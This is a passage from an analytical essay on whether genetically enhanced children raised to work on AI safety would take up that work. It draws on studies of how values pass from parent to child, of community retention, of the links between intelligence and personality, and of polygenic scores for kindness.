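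So an intensive political upbringing gives parents strong early influence over a child's views, but that influence may not last. The way this happens is worrying for parents who want a child to work on AI safety. They would talk about AI constantly, and the child would probably grow up fascinated by it. That fascination could easily outlast the belief that AI is dangerous, and a brilliant young adult who is still fascinated by AI but no longer thinks it dangerous is well prepared to build the kind of AI the parents feared.

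### Children who know and refuse

Ojeda and Hatemi (2015), in *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, distinguished two ways parents can fail to pass on their party identification. A child may be wrong about what the parents believe, or may know and choose something else. Ordinary surveys can't tell these apart because they compare only the parent's answer with the child's. They can even count a failure as a success, as when a child of Republicans wrongly thinks the parents are Democrats and becomes a Republican to rebel.

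Ojeda and Hatemi used two American surveys that also asked children which party they thought their parents supported. The table gives the results for mothers. The results for fathers, available only in the earlier survey, were almost the same.

| Child | 1988 survey (4,963 pairs) | 2006–2008 survey (2,048 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the mother's party and adopts it | 46.5% | 48.8% |
| Knows it and rejects it | 23.3% | 18.0% |
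| Is mistaken, and adopts the supposed party | 18.5% | 20.2% |
| Is mistaken, and rejects the supposed party | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Fewer than half the children knew their mother's party and adopted it. PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children* reports that the same two researchers later extended the work to 4,852 parent–child pairs from three long-running studies.

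Parents with a mission could correct their children's mistakes about what they believe. Children who had heard more political talk at home knew their mother's party better, but the talk made them no more likely to adopt it. This agrees with the later finding that children from political households are better informed but no keener to adopt their parents' politics. Among children who knew their mother's party, two thirds adopted it in the first survey and 73% in the second. If every child had known their mother's party and adopted it at those rates, between a quarter and a third would still have rejected it.

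Children who felt more supported by their parents were more likely to adopt the party they believed their parents favored. The researchers measured support by asking whether parents listened to the child's worries, understood the child's feelings, and would lend a few hundred dollars in an emergency. The correlation between mother and child was also higher when both parents had the same affiliation (0.48) than when they didn't (0.21).

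Party membership requires little commitment, however, since nobody has to change career to be a Republican. If two-thirds of children adopt a party label, that is probably an upper limit for the share who would adopt a vocation, unless the parents can control much more of the child's life than an ordinary family does.

### Communities that keep their children

Some communities do control much more, and in a few of them nearly everyone raised there stays. The figures below are approximate and don't all measure the same thing. For the Amish, researchers count children who join the church as adults. The figure for Jehovah's Witnesses comes from a 2014 Pew Research Center survey that asked adults about their childhood and present religion.

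| Community | Children who stay as adults | Schooling | Contact with outsiders | What leavers lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutterites | 85–95% | On the colony, often ending in the mid-teens | Little | Home, work and any share of the property |
| Amish | About 85% | Ends at about 14 | Limited by dress, language and transport | Community support, and close contact with family if they leave after baptism |
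| Kibbutzim | About half | Full secondary school, often university | Extensive, especially in the army | Home and any share of the property |
| Jehovah's Witnesses (US) | About a third | Mostly ordinary schools | Daily | Contact with believing family and friends, if they leave after baptism |

The Amish and the Hutterites are Anabaptists, Christians who baptise only people old enough to choose. The Amish run family farms and workshops among other Americans, speak a German dialect at home and restrict technology. Hutterites live in rural colonies of around a hundred people and own everything in common. Socialist pioneers founded the kibbutzim, Israeli settlements that also had common ownership. For decades most kibbutzim raised children together in special houses, partly hoping to produce a new kind of person without selfish habits.

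The kibbutzim and the Hutterite colonies had similar property rules, under which someone who left could take almost nothing. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that expelled Hutterites had no claim on a colony's assets. Yet the kibbutzim lost about half their children and the Hutterites far fewer. A young person from a kibbutz had a full education, spoke the national language and had served in the army with people from across the country, and so could replace what they gave up by leaving. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that better-educated and more skilled kibbutz members were the most likely to leave.

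A social penalty for leaving is not enough to keep children in a faith either. Jehovah's Witnesses shun baptised members who leave, sometimes including close relatives, yet they keep only about a third of the Americans who grew up in the faith. Their children go to school and later work with people outside the faith, so they can see how others live and make friends before they leave.

Stricter Amish groups keep more of their children in the church. Around Holmes County, Ohio, one of the largest Amish settlements, the New Order Amish have kept roughly 60% of their children. They permit more technology and contact with outsiders than a stricter group nearby, which has kept more than 95%. Strictness may not explain the whole gap, because families already half inclined to leave may prefer the more relaxed churches.

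Communities like the Amish are also a selected group, because retention rates are available only for communities that lasted. Most of the utopian settlements that reformers founded in nineteenth-century America broke up within a generation, so a new group that copied Amish rules could not count on Amish results. But the comparison suggests that high retention requires children to grow up apart from other ways of living, to have skills that are worth much more inside the community than outside it, and to face a serious loss if they leave. Removing even one of these conditions seems to lead many people to leave.

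### Why a scientist's education gets in the way

A child who is to solve an open scientific problem needs nearly the opposite. Amish schooling stops at about 14, an exemption that the US Supreme Court upheld in 1972 in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. A future researcher at that age has at least ten more years of study ahead, much of it with teachers the parents did not choose. Research also depends on reading people who disagree and finding errors in what one has been taught. Someone who is good at this in mathematics will sooner or later question the parents' reasons for the mission in the same way.

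A community can train its children intellectually and still keep them separate from wider society. In strictly Orthodox Jewish communities, many young men spend years learning to argue about the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, and most of them stay in the community. But they argue about an agreed body of texts, within a shared faith, and the skill earns little elsewhere. AI research has no agreed texts, and its skills are among the best paid in the world. The conflict between training and separation therefore comes more from teaching a subject that is open to anyone and valuable everywhere than from teaching a child to think.

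University also exposes students to rival views, as it did the students from right-wing homes whom Dinas described. It exposes them to rival employers too, and for an enhanced child who loves AI, the obvious one is a company that builds it. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), which lists ways intelligence enhancement might make AI more dangerous, notes that money and status already draw people into building large AI systems despite loud public warnings. Children who grow up hearing those warnings may still take these jobs for the salaries.

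Parents could still try to isolate the child and bring in tutors, but that might backfire. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen speculates that some very bright children end up building AI because they had few equals. They get used to ambitious projects that one person can do without anyone's permission, and AI is the most exciting of these. Benson-Tilsen expects that children with plenty of equally clever friends would be more inclined to work with other people. If so, a lonely childhood devoted to AI safety is a poor way to produce someone who will exercise restraint. But friends, as the survey of Australian students showed, compete with parents for influence over politics and causes.

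### John Stuart Mill and the Polgár sisters

John Stuart Mill's upbringing is often cited as proof that determined parents can produce the kind of child they want. His father, James Mill, educated him to carry on the work of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that laws should aim at the greatest happiness. John, the eldest son, was born in 1806. He began Greek at three and Latin at eight, and his father kept him away from other boys so that they would not influence him. By his late teens he was actively campaigning for Bentham's ideas.

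At 20, John Stuart Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realised he would not, and fell into a depression that lasted for months. He wrote in his *Autobiography* that his education had trained him to analyse but had neglected his feelings, and that Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover. He remained a reformer and still called himself a utilitarian, but he rejected Bentham's view that pleasures differ only in quantity, and he gave individuality a place that his father, James Mill, had not. James Mill had raised a very able successor, who rewrote the doctrine he was taught. The sponsor of an AI safety programme might be delighted or horrified by a similar outcome, depending on what the successor changed.

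László Polgár, a Hungarian educational psychologist, believed that parents could make a genius of any healthy child. He and his wife Klára taught their three daughters at home and specialised in chess. László trained all three to a very high standard, and two made chess their life's work. Susan became women's world champion. Judit became a grandmaster at 15, the youngest ever at the time, and later ranked eighth in the world among all players. Sofia had one of the best tournament results of the century at 14, but later gave up top-level competition for art.

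Chess is also an unusually easy cause to pass on to a child. Children can enjoy it at four, wins come early and often, and nobody disputes who won. Research on making AI safe has very few of these advantages. *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes it as a field where experiments give little relevant information and researchers often don't yet know which questions to ask.

We can't tell from these two families how often such an upbringing works, because people remember these cases for their results. If a thousand families tried the same thing and ten succeeded, books would describe the ten. Most disappointing prodigies are not famous, though William James Sidis is an exception. His father trained him from infancy and he entered Harvard at 11, but he spent much of his adult life in clerical jobs and avoided attention. The parents were also clever and driven, so their children probably inherited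 some of these qualities. László Polgár considered adopting three boys and repeating the experiment, which would have helped to separate the effects of upbringing and genes, but Klára talked him out of it.

### Producing many children instead of relying on one

Benson-Tilsen doesn't claim that the children will obey. In an online discussion, a commenter suggested that a single person 7 SD above average in intelligence might be enough to save the situation. Benson-Tilsen replied that coercion is bad, and that without it a supergenius might not want to work on whatever matters most. Benson-Tilsen's solution is to have many such people, which raises the chance that at least one will choose that work.

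Benson-Tilsen also wants to keep the hope of reducing AI risk separate from the actual programme, using what *New cause area* (2026) calls a "motivational firewall". Parents would choose enhancement for their own reasons, and nobody would press them or their children to serve humanity. This protects the children from some of the pressure the plan could otherwise put on them, and it means giving up the idea of raising a child for the cause. But parents could still ignore the firewall, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* acknowledges that those who use the technology may be unusually inclined to enlist their children in their own ideologies.

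A commenter on the same essay pointed out that some 11 million people have an IQ above 145, a figure later revised to about 6 or 7 million, and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Even on the generous assumption that 6,000 people now do so full time and all score above 145, that is only about one in a thousand. Most of the others chose their careers before AI looked dangerous, so a larger share of children who grow up with the problem should choose to work on it. A tenth would be close to the earlier estimate that 7 to 12% of children match very committed parents. A third would be optimistic, particularly with the firewall in place.

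| Share who choose the work | Recruits from 100 children | Recruits from 1,000 children | Children needed for a 95% chance of at least one recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 100 | 29 |
| 1 in 3 | 33 | 333 | 8 |

The answer works quite well on these numbers. Even if nine in ten do something else, a programme of a thousand children would supply a hundred researchers, and the rest could cure diseases or write novels. Benson-Tilsen argues that their work would help too, since a society whose own people are curing cancer has less reason to gamble on AI.

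The table counts everyone who is willing, but the plan calls for people 7 SD above average. If the method described earlier, repeated selection in the laboratory, used a score that correlates at one third with intelligence, children of average parents would on average be 3.3 SD above the population mean, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Only about one in 20,000 would reach 7 SD. If a tenth of those chose the work, the programme would need about 200,000 children for each recruit, or 60,000 if a third did. With a score as good as the one Nucleus reported, which had a correlation of 0.44, about one child in 530 would reach 7 SD, and the programme would need about 5,300 or 1,600 children per recruit. These figures assume that the bell curve holds far beyond the range where anyone has checked it. Exceptional parents would greatly reduce the number of children needed, and people at 4 or 5 SD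 might be enough. But "many" could mean tens of thousands of births rather than a few dozen.

The last column of the table also assumes that each child decides independently. If the children instead know one another and decide together, there might be a one-in-ten chance that the whole group takes up the cause. The expected number of recruits from 1,000 children would still be 100, but there would be a 90% chance of getting none. Benson-Tilsen expects the children to have varied backgrounds and grow up in different places, which would reduce this danger. *HIA and X-risk part 2* still lists the possibility that an early group forms a close community and ends up concentrated in building AI.

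A larger programme would not change the proportions, either. If a tenth of the children work on safety and a fifth on making AI more powerful, 1,000 children would add 100 people to safety and 200 to AI development, and 10,000 would add 1,000 and 2,000. Safety research would gain overall only if its recruits achieved more per person. They might, because solving the safety problem may depend on a few extraordinary insights. But the essay also lists reasons to expect the reverse, such as that improving AI is easier for many people to work on in parallel.

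Benson-Tilsen accepts the objection but answers that a society which steers its cleverest people into dangerous work has a problem that itself needs more brainpower to solve. That may be true, but the extra brainpower helps only if enough of the enhanced people choose to work on that problem, and whether they would was already in doubt.

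## Whether higher intelligence changes what people value

Like upbringing and friends, higher intelligence could turn an enhanced child away from the parents' aims, because it might change what a person cares about. The genetic variants that raise intelligence might do the same. When Benson-Tilsen published the overview of enhancement methods discussed earlier, one reader objected that, in their experience, cleverer people seemed to have less empathy. The reader also feared that extreme intelligence would alter personality in unpredictable ways, perhaps causing depression or psychopathic behaviour. Benson-Tilsen responded to the claim about empathy by asking for statistics.

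Psychologists have plenty of evidence on how intelligence relates to values, mostly correlations. A correlation of 0.2 counts as large on this subject. Nearly all the figures describe people within the ordinary range of ability, so they are much better evidence about a child who gains 7 IQ points than about one who gains 50.

### Kindness and cooperation

Researchers usually describe personality by five broad traits, measured with questionnaires. Agreeableness, which covers kindness, trust and willingness to cooperate, is the trait closest to the worry about children's values. Anglim and colleagues (2022) combined 272 studies of 162,636 people and found that intelligence was most strongly related to two other traits. More intelligent people tended to be more open to new experiences and ideas (a correlation of 0.20) and slightly less neurotic, or prone to anxiety and low mood (−0.09). The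 psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams quotes the team's conclusion that "intelligence is relatively unrelated to whether someone is a kind and moral person."

*Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023), a larger analysis that drew on more than two million people, found a similar result. General mental ability had almost no correlation with agreeableness (−0.01), cooperation (0.00), lack of aggression (0.00) or Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others (0.01). More intelligent people were a little more trusting (0.07) and rather more tolerant (0.18).

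The apparent exception, a link between intelligence and compassion, depends on one questionnaire that American high-school students filled in for the Project Talent survey in 1960. The correlation between the two traits was 0.21 across 357,568 people, almost all of them from that survey. When Stanek and Ones left it out, in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, the correlation across the remaining 3,021 people was −0.01.

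Individual studies have found both positive and negative correlations. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs its own psychological surveys, found a correlation of 0.12 between IQ and self-rated empathy. A study of twins, *Personality and intelligence*, found no relation between cognitive ability and cooperativeness. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* supports the critics best, with a correlation of −0.24 between ability and agreeableness. At that rate, people 2 SD above average in ability would be about half an SD less agreeable than average. One sample can't outweigh hundreds that average nearly zero, but it shows that the correlation varies with the people tested and the questionnaire used.

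All these studies rely on people's descriptions of themselves. A clever person may recognise the flattering answer more easily, which would hide a real lack of kindness. Experiments with money avoid this problem. The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos had people play a repeated game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round, but both do better in the long run by cooperating. Groups with high and low reasoning scores began with similar rates of cooperation. The rate then rose to nearly full cooperation in the high-scoring groups and fell in the low-scoring ones. This is reassuring about people who have to deal with one another again, but it is better evidence of foresight than of kindness. Someone powerful enough not to need other people's cooperation would lose this reason to cooperate.

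The pattern looks much the same among gifted people, usually defined as those with an IQ of at least 130. According to research reviewed in *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?*, gifted adolescents score about half an SD higher than others on openness and about a quarter of an SD lower on neuroticism. People above 130 are on average about 2.4 SD above the mean in intelligence. Multiplying that by the correlations from Anglim and colleagues predicts differences of 0.47 and −0.21 SD, close to those observed. For these two traits, the relationship seems to stay linear up to an IQ of about 135, with no sign of a different kind of character at that level.

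### Psychopathy and violent crime

The reader's fear of psychopathic behaviour is easier to check, because clinicians have studied it for decades. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera et al., 2019) combined the results of earlier studies. More intelligent people scored slightly lower on psychopathy overall (−0.07). They were also less likely to have antisocial personality disorder (−0.13) or conduct disorder, a pattern of aggression and rule-breaking in childhood (−0.13). But oppositional defiant disorder, habitual defiance of adults, was very slightly more common in brighter children (0.06).

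The overall figure for psychopathy combines two opposite results. Callousness and lack of remorse, the traits closest to what the reader meant by low empathy, were less common among intelligent people (−0.16), while superficial charm, lying and manipulation were more common (0.14). Both effects are small, but the second would matter in an enhanced person because a highly intelligent manipulator would be harder to detect than an unintelligent bully.

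The largest study of intelligence and crime, *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime…* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012), followed about 80% of the men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. It linked the scores of 700,514 men on an intelligence test, taken for military service at about 18, to their convictions up to 2009. The test used a nine-point scale on which two points equal one standard deviation. Men with a violent conviction scored on average more than a point lower than the rest, and the conviction rate fell with each step up the scale, including the highest.

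Poverty, which might both lower test scores and lead to crime, seems to explain little of this link. When the Swedish team controlled for family income, single motherhood and the size of the town, the coefficient for intelligence hardly changed, moving from −0.19 to −0.18. Other research suggests that class matters less to crime than many people assume. *Assessing Patterns of Anti-Social and Risky Behaviour in the Millennium Cohort Study* cites an early meta-analysis of 35 studies in which the average link between class and crime was only −0.09. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, a study of more than 650,000 Finns and their siblings, concluded that low family income in childhood did not itself cause later arrests for violent crime.

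Families differ in more than income, so Frisell and colleagues also compared brothers. Between full brothers, the coefficient shrank to −0.10. Some of this reduction comes from errors in the test, which matter more when the true differences are small, as they are between brothers. If the test was as reliable as the researchers believed, errors alone would have reduced the coefficient to between −0.14 and −0.17. The rest of the reduction means that something else in these families contributes to both low scores and crime. After allowing for test errors, about 60 to 70% of the link remains between brothers.

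In the researchers' model, about 5.5% of men of average intelligence would have a violent conviction, compared with 2.4% of men one standard deviation above average. The comparison of brothers is a better guide to the effect of intelligence itself, and with its coefficient the rate would fall from 5.5% to 3.6%.

Clever offenders may also be better at avoiding conviction, but that can't fully explain the link, since Frisell and colleagues note that it also appears when people report their own offences. A more serious limitation is that most of the convictions studied, which range from threats and assault to homicide, are for crimes that need no planning. A person could have no inclination to assault anyone and still be willing to cause great harm in pursuit of a goal, and conviction records do not measure that willingness.

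### Religion and politics

Intelligence has a clearer connection with what people believe. *The Negative Intelligence–Religiosity Relation* (Zuckerman and colleagues, 2019) analysed 83 studies and found correlations between −0.20 and −0.23, so more intelligent people are on average less religious. Miron Zuckerman told PsyPost, in *Meta-analysis of 83 studies produces very strong evidence for a negative relationship*, that the evidence for the link was very strong but the link was small. A correlation of −0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in religiosity, and many intelligent people are devout. *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* reports that most studies find a negative link but that its strength varies widely. *The negative intelligence-religiosity link may be differentiated according to cognitive test g-loadings* (Dürlinger, 2026) suggests that the link may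 vary with the test and, among Christians, with the denomination.

Zuckerman's team tested whether intelligent people are less religious because they spend longer in education and many students lose their faith at university. They found no support for this, according to the abstract, which the blogger Rosa Rubicondior (2023) reprints. They did find some support for a different explanation, that intelligent people are more inclined to work through a question analytically than to trust their first intuition. But tests of analytic thinking also partly measure intelligence, so this explanation may add little to the original finding.

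Learning probably plays a larger part in other attitudes. Psychologists distinguish fluid ability, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which depends on acquired knowledge. Anglim and colleagues found that openness correlates more strongly with crystallised ability than with fluid ability. In Stanek and Ones's tables, tolerance has a correlation of 0.18 with general mental ability but −0.07 with fluid ability. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from partly different groups of people, but it suggests that tolerance depends more on what intelligent people have read and been taught than on their reasoning power. If so, an enhanced child's tolerance would depend heavily on education.

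The most direct evidence on politics comes from a study of siblings by Tobias Edwards and collaborators at the University of Minnesota, described in Dolan (2024), *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism*. The study covered 82 pairs of biological siblings, 96 pairs of adopted siblings and 35 mixed pairs. The sibling with the higher IQ tended to be more liberal and less authoritarian, as did the sibling with the higher polygenic score for cognitive performance or for years of education. Because the siblings grew up in the same home, differences between homes can't explain the result.

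Comparisons of genetic scores are most informative for the biological pairs, because chance alone determines which of a couple's variants each child inherits. Adopted siblings come from different birth families, which may differ in many other ways. There were only 82 biological pairs, a small number for detecting a weak effect. Edwards also warned that the variants in the scores may affect political beliefs in ways that don't involve intelligence.

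The more intelligent siblings were less conservative about taxes and public spending, whereas most earlier studies had found intelligent people more conservative on these questions. Edwards suggested that the relationship may have changed over time, and pointed out that intellectuals have often supported tyrannical regimes. How intelligence affects people's politics seems to depend on when and where they live, so we can't deduce from a 2017 survey of Americans what a very intelligent person born in 2030 will think about AI.

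Religious parents have a more specific reason to expect disagreement, because studies have fairly consistently linked higher intelligence with lower religiosity. Parents who want a child to work on AI safety have no comparable evidence either way. No study has measured whether intelligence makes people more likely to take a distant danger seriously when their career would benefit from ignoring it.

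### How selecting one trait moves another

Selecting embryos for intelligence may unintentionally change other traits. For example, decades of breeding dairy cows for high milk yield also made them less fertile, because some genetic variants that increase milk yield reduce fertility.

A genetic variant can influence both intelligence and another trait in two ways. It may affect each separately, for example by acting in two parts of the brain. Or it may directly affect only intelligence, which then changes the other trait through the person's experience. For example, a variant could make someone less religious by making them better at finding flaws in arguments. In the first case, the side effect would occur whatever the child's surroundings, while in the second it would depend on which arguments the child heard.

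Geneticists combine both routes into a single number, the genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the genetic influences on two traits coincide. The side effect of selection, known as the correlated response, follows from it:

shift in second trait = rise in intelligence × genetic correlation × √(heritability of second trait ÷ heritability of intelligence)

The square root is there because the genetic correlation applies only to the genetic part of each trait. Suppose that selection raises intelligence by 3.3 SD, the estimate for repeated selection in the laboratory. If intelligence has a heritability of 0.7, the genetic part has an SD of √0.7, or 0.84, so the rise equals about 3.9 genetic SDs. With a genetic correlation of 0.2, the second trait moves by 0.79 of its own genetic SDs. If that trait has a heritability of 0.4, each of these is worth √0.4, or 0.63, ordinary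 SDs. The whole calculation is:

3.3 × 0.2 × √(0.4 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.5 SD

A shift of half an SD, equivalent to about 7.5 points on an IQ scale, would be easy to see in a group of enhanced people but hard to notice in any one of them. For a couple choosing the best of ten embryos, with an expected gain of 7 IQ points, the same calculation gives a shift of only 0.07 SD. Side effects on character are therefore a minor concern for the embryo selection that companies sell today, but a real concern for methods meant to add 50 points.

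Genetic correlations can be much higher than 0.2. *Genome-wide association study of cognitive functions and educational attainment in UK Biobank* reports a genetic correlation of 0.73 between verbal-numerical reasoning and educational attainment, meaning the length of a person's education. With the same heritabilities, a 3.3 SD rise in intelligence would raise educational attainment by 1.8 SD, presumably in large part because intelligent people do well at school and stay longer.

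There are few good estimates of the genetic correlations between intelligence and traits such as kindness. Researchers often use ordinary correlations instead, though the two can differ. The table applies the formula to the correlations given above, with the same heritabilities throughout.

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Estimated shift after a 3.3 SD rise |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.20 | +0.5 SD |
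| Tolerance | 0.18 | +0.4 SD |
| Charm, lying and manipulation | 0.14 | +0.3 SD |
| Trust | 0.07 | +0.2 SD |
| Cooperation | 0.00 | none |
| Agreeableness | −0.01 | almost none |
| Callousness and lack of remorse | −0.16 | −0.4 SD |
| Religiosity | −0.20 to −0.23 | −0.5 to −0.6 SD |

On these estimates, the average enhanced person would be more open-minded, less religious and less callous than the average person today, and about as kind and cooperative. But small shifts in an average have larger effects at the extremes. About 2.3% of people are more than 2 SD above average in manipulativeness. If the whole distribution moved up by 0.35 SD (the unrounded figure for that row), that share would roughly double to 5%. A programme of 1,000 children would then include about 50 who are more manipulative than about 98% of people today, compared with 23 in an ordinary group of 1,000.

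Some direct evidence on side effects comes from the new score that predicted differences between siblings. Its developers, who use it commercially, tested more than 5,000 American children aged 9 and 10 for psychological problems. Children who scored one SD higher had about 0.1 SD fewer behaviour problems such as aggression, and those with high scores had no more autistic traits than others. Among British adults, the sibling with the higher score tended to be slightly less neurotic and more satisfied with friendships, though no happier in general. The children's results may partly reflect their homes, but they still count against the idea that the variants used for selection commonly cause antisocial behaviour, at least among people whose scores occur naturally.

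### Why prediction fails far above the normal range

These relationships are hard to test at the level of intelligence the AI safety plan requires because very few people reach it. A random sample of three million would include only about 95 people more than 4 SD above average, and a sample the size of Anglim and colleagues' would include about five. The Swedish study probably included about 22, but the military's scale put them in the same top category as everyone with an IQ above about 126.

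Ninety-five people are too few to reveal a rare but dangerous trait. If 1% of ordinary people had it, researchers would expect to find about one case among the 95. If the rate were three times as high in this group, they would expect about three, and chance often produces a difference of that size. One of the best-known studies of people near this level followed 320 Americans who reached the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13. The researchers mostly recorded degrees, jobs and achievements, not moral character. There is nobody to study at 7 SD, the plan's target.

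Even a good study of natural geniuses might be a poor guide to enhanced people, because the two groups would reach the same intelligence in different ways. The laboratory method would raise a polygenic score to 10 SD above average to gain 3.3 SD of intelligence. Someone who reaches that level naturally would typically have a score only about 1.1 SD above average, and the rest would come from genetic variants not included in the score, upbringing and luck. Any side effect specific to the variants in the score would therefore be about nine times as strong in the enhanced person. An effect of 0.05 SD for each SD of score, which would be hard to detect in most studies, would add up to half an SD in the enhanced person.

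Benson-Tilsen's *Downside risks of genomic selection* gives several further reasons why predictions could fail. One is that a score measures the trait imperfectly. Selecting strongly for a high score favours whatever raises the score most easily, which may eventually stop raising intelligence and start to disturb something else. Similarly, a student who practises only past exam papers may keep getting better marks after their understanding has stopped improving.

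At very high levels, intelligence might also stop being associated with the other qualities people value. In the general population, more intelligent people tend to be healthier, hold steady jobs and stay out of prison. This may be because they have enough intelligence to manage everyday life. If so, another 50 IQ points would do little to improve these outcomes.

Genes may interact, too. Polygenic scores assume that each variant adds the same small amount regardless of the person's other variants. Benson-Tilsen illustrates the danger with Robert Wadlow, who grew to almost nine feet, had circulation problems and died at 22. Wadlow's height came from a hormonal abnormality, not an unusual collection of ordinary variants, but if it caused some of his illness, the example shows how interactions could go unnoticed. Any 50 variants for height might be harmless together, because the circulation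 can handle a few extra centimetres, while a thousand would produce a body that the heart can't supply. The brain may have comparable limits, and exceeding some of them could affect emotion or self-control before it affected test scores.

Benson-Tilsen's last reason is the most relevant to values. Researchers can build a score only for something they can measure in hundreds of thousands of people. An IQ test takes minutes, but nobody has an equally good test of wisdom or kindness. If some variants that raise intelligence also reduce kindness, a laboratory that can't measure kindness would select those variants without knowing about that effect. Parents who also wanted to select for kindness would have no reliable score to use. The near-zero correlations for agreeableness are somewhat reassuring, since a strong conflict between intelligence and kindness should have shown up in them. But they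 come from short questionnaires, which could miss part of what people mean by kindness.

The main reply is that most known genetic effects add up. The geneticists William Hill, Michael Goddard and Peter Visscher reviewed the evidence in 2008 and concluded that genetic interactions contribute little to differences between individuals in complex traits. Experiments with plants suggest that these effects can keep adding up far beyond the natural range. Researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for high oil content in 1896, and after about a hundred generations the kernels contained roughly four times as much oil as at the start, far more than those of any plant in the original population.

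Benson-Tilsen applies this reasoning to people with a simplified example. Suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally and each has an even chance of being the helpful version. An average person has 5,000 helpful versions and the SD is 50, so someone 7 SD above average has 5,350. Benson-Tilsen argued in reply to the worried reader that people born with 5,250 or 5,300 are fine, so it would be strange if 50 more caused serious psychological problems.

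The example makes a sudden breakdown look unlikely, but it assumes things nobody knows. In this model, a person with 5,300 helpful versions is at 6 SD, a level that about eight people alive would reach by chance. Nobody has identified these people or examined their characters, so Benson-Tilsen has no evidence that they are fine. About 2,300 people would have 5,250 or more, and nobody has studied them as a group either.

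Even if genes act additively, raising intelligence could still have side effects. The half-SD shift calculated above comes from a formula that assumes all effects are additive. The maize experiment shows that selection can keep changing the chosen trait, but breeding for one trait has often harmed others. Chickens bred to grow fast, for instance, are prone to lameness and heart failure. A person's values also depend on experience, which may not change in proportion to the number of helpful variants. Someone at 7 SD, for example, would have far fewer intellectual equals than someone at 2 SD.

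A cautious programme could raise intelligence in stages and study each group before going further. This would replace much of the guesswork with evidence, but slowly. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, followed 10,000 British children and found that genetic scores for general ability predicted almost none of the differences in ability in infancy and 12% by early adulthood. If the effects on character take as long to appear, researchers would have to wait about 20 years to assess each stage, and by then the children would be adults deciding for themselves how to use their abilities.

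## Choosing a child's character through its genes

Since higher intelligence does little to make people kinder, one proposed safeguard is to select for kindness separately. A laboratory would score each embryo for agreeableness, honesty or low aggression as well as for intelligence, and the parents would pick one that scored well on both. This safeguard would not depend on parents winning arguments with a child cleverer than they are. Some people would make it compulsory; one participant in an online discussion of enhancement wanted prison sentences for anyone who genetically raised a child's intelligence without also selecting for concern for others.

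### What a score for kindness needs

A score for kindness has to come from a very large genetic study. Like the personality research described earlier, such studies rely mostly on people's descriptions of themselves. Honesty is especially hard to measure this way, because dishonest people can describe themselves as honest.

The main source on the progress of such scores is Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues (2025), *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*. They pooled data from 46 groups of volunteers, with between 611,000 and 1.14 million people for each of the five broad personality traits. *Nature* published the final version in September 2026, but the figures below come from the May 2025 preprint. According to QIMR Berghofer's *Genes linked to personality traits may influence our health, wealth, work* (2026), this is the largest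 genetic study of personality to date.

Self-ratings were less of a problem than one might expect. In Estonia, the team compared the self-ratings of about 74,000 people with ratings of about 20,000 people by someone close to them. For agreeableness, the genetic correlation between the two kinds of rating was 0.95, so nearly the same variants are associated with calling oneself kind and with seeming kind to friends and relatives.

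Agreeableness also had a genetic correlation of only 0.65 between regions of the Western world and 0.68 between questionnaires, while the other four traits all had correlations above 0.8. Variants associated with agreeableness in one country or on one questionnaire therefore predict it less well in another. The team found 39 separate DNA locations associated with agreeableness, compared with 258 for extraversion and 703 for neuroticism.

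The genetic score must also predict differences between siblings, and scores for personality lose less of their predictive strength within families than scores for intelligence do. Among fraternal twins in the Netherlands and Britain, genetic scores for personality predicted differences in personality as strongly as they did among strangers. Scores for cognitive ability keep only about 80% of their predictive strength within families, and scores for educational attainment about 60%. The advantages of a good home apparently do little to inflate the predictions from personality scores.

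### How far ten embryos would move a child

The table applies the formula used earlier for intelligence to each personality trait. The explained variance for the three middle traits is the square of the average correlation that Schwaba and colleagues found in five groups of people.

| Trait | Variance that common variants account for | Variance that current scores explain | Expected shift from choosing the best of ten embryos |
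|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 9.3% | 3.6% | 0.21 SD |
| Openness | 7.4% | 2.9% | 0.19 SD |
| Conscientiousness | 7.1% | 2.6% | 0.17 SD |
| Neuroticism | 8.3% | 2.6% | 0.17 SD |
| Agreeableness | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.11 SD |
| Intelligence | at least 33% | 12–19% | 0.38–0.48 SD |

Agreeableness, the trait that matters most for this safeguard, is the one that DNA predicts worst. A score that explains 1% of the variance has a correlation of 0.10 with the trait, and siblings' spread is 0.71 of the population's, so:

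1.54 × 0.10 × 0.71 ≈ 0.11 SD

If parents chose the embryo predicted to be the most agreeable out of ten, a child who would otherwise have been exactly average would be expected to be more agreeable than 54% of people instead of 50%. Among 1,000 ordinary children, about 23 are more than two standard deviations below average in agreeableness. If all their parents had chosen embryos this way, there would still be about 17.

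Selecting for kindness also reduces the gain in intelligence, because the embryo with the highest score for one is rarely the highest for the other. If the two scores are unrelated and parents weight them equally, each gain shrinks by a factor of √2. With the 12% intelligence score, the expected gain falls from 5.7 IQ points to 4.0, and the expected increase in agreeableness is 0.08 SD, which few parents would notice.

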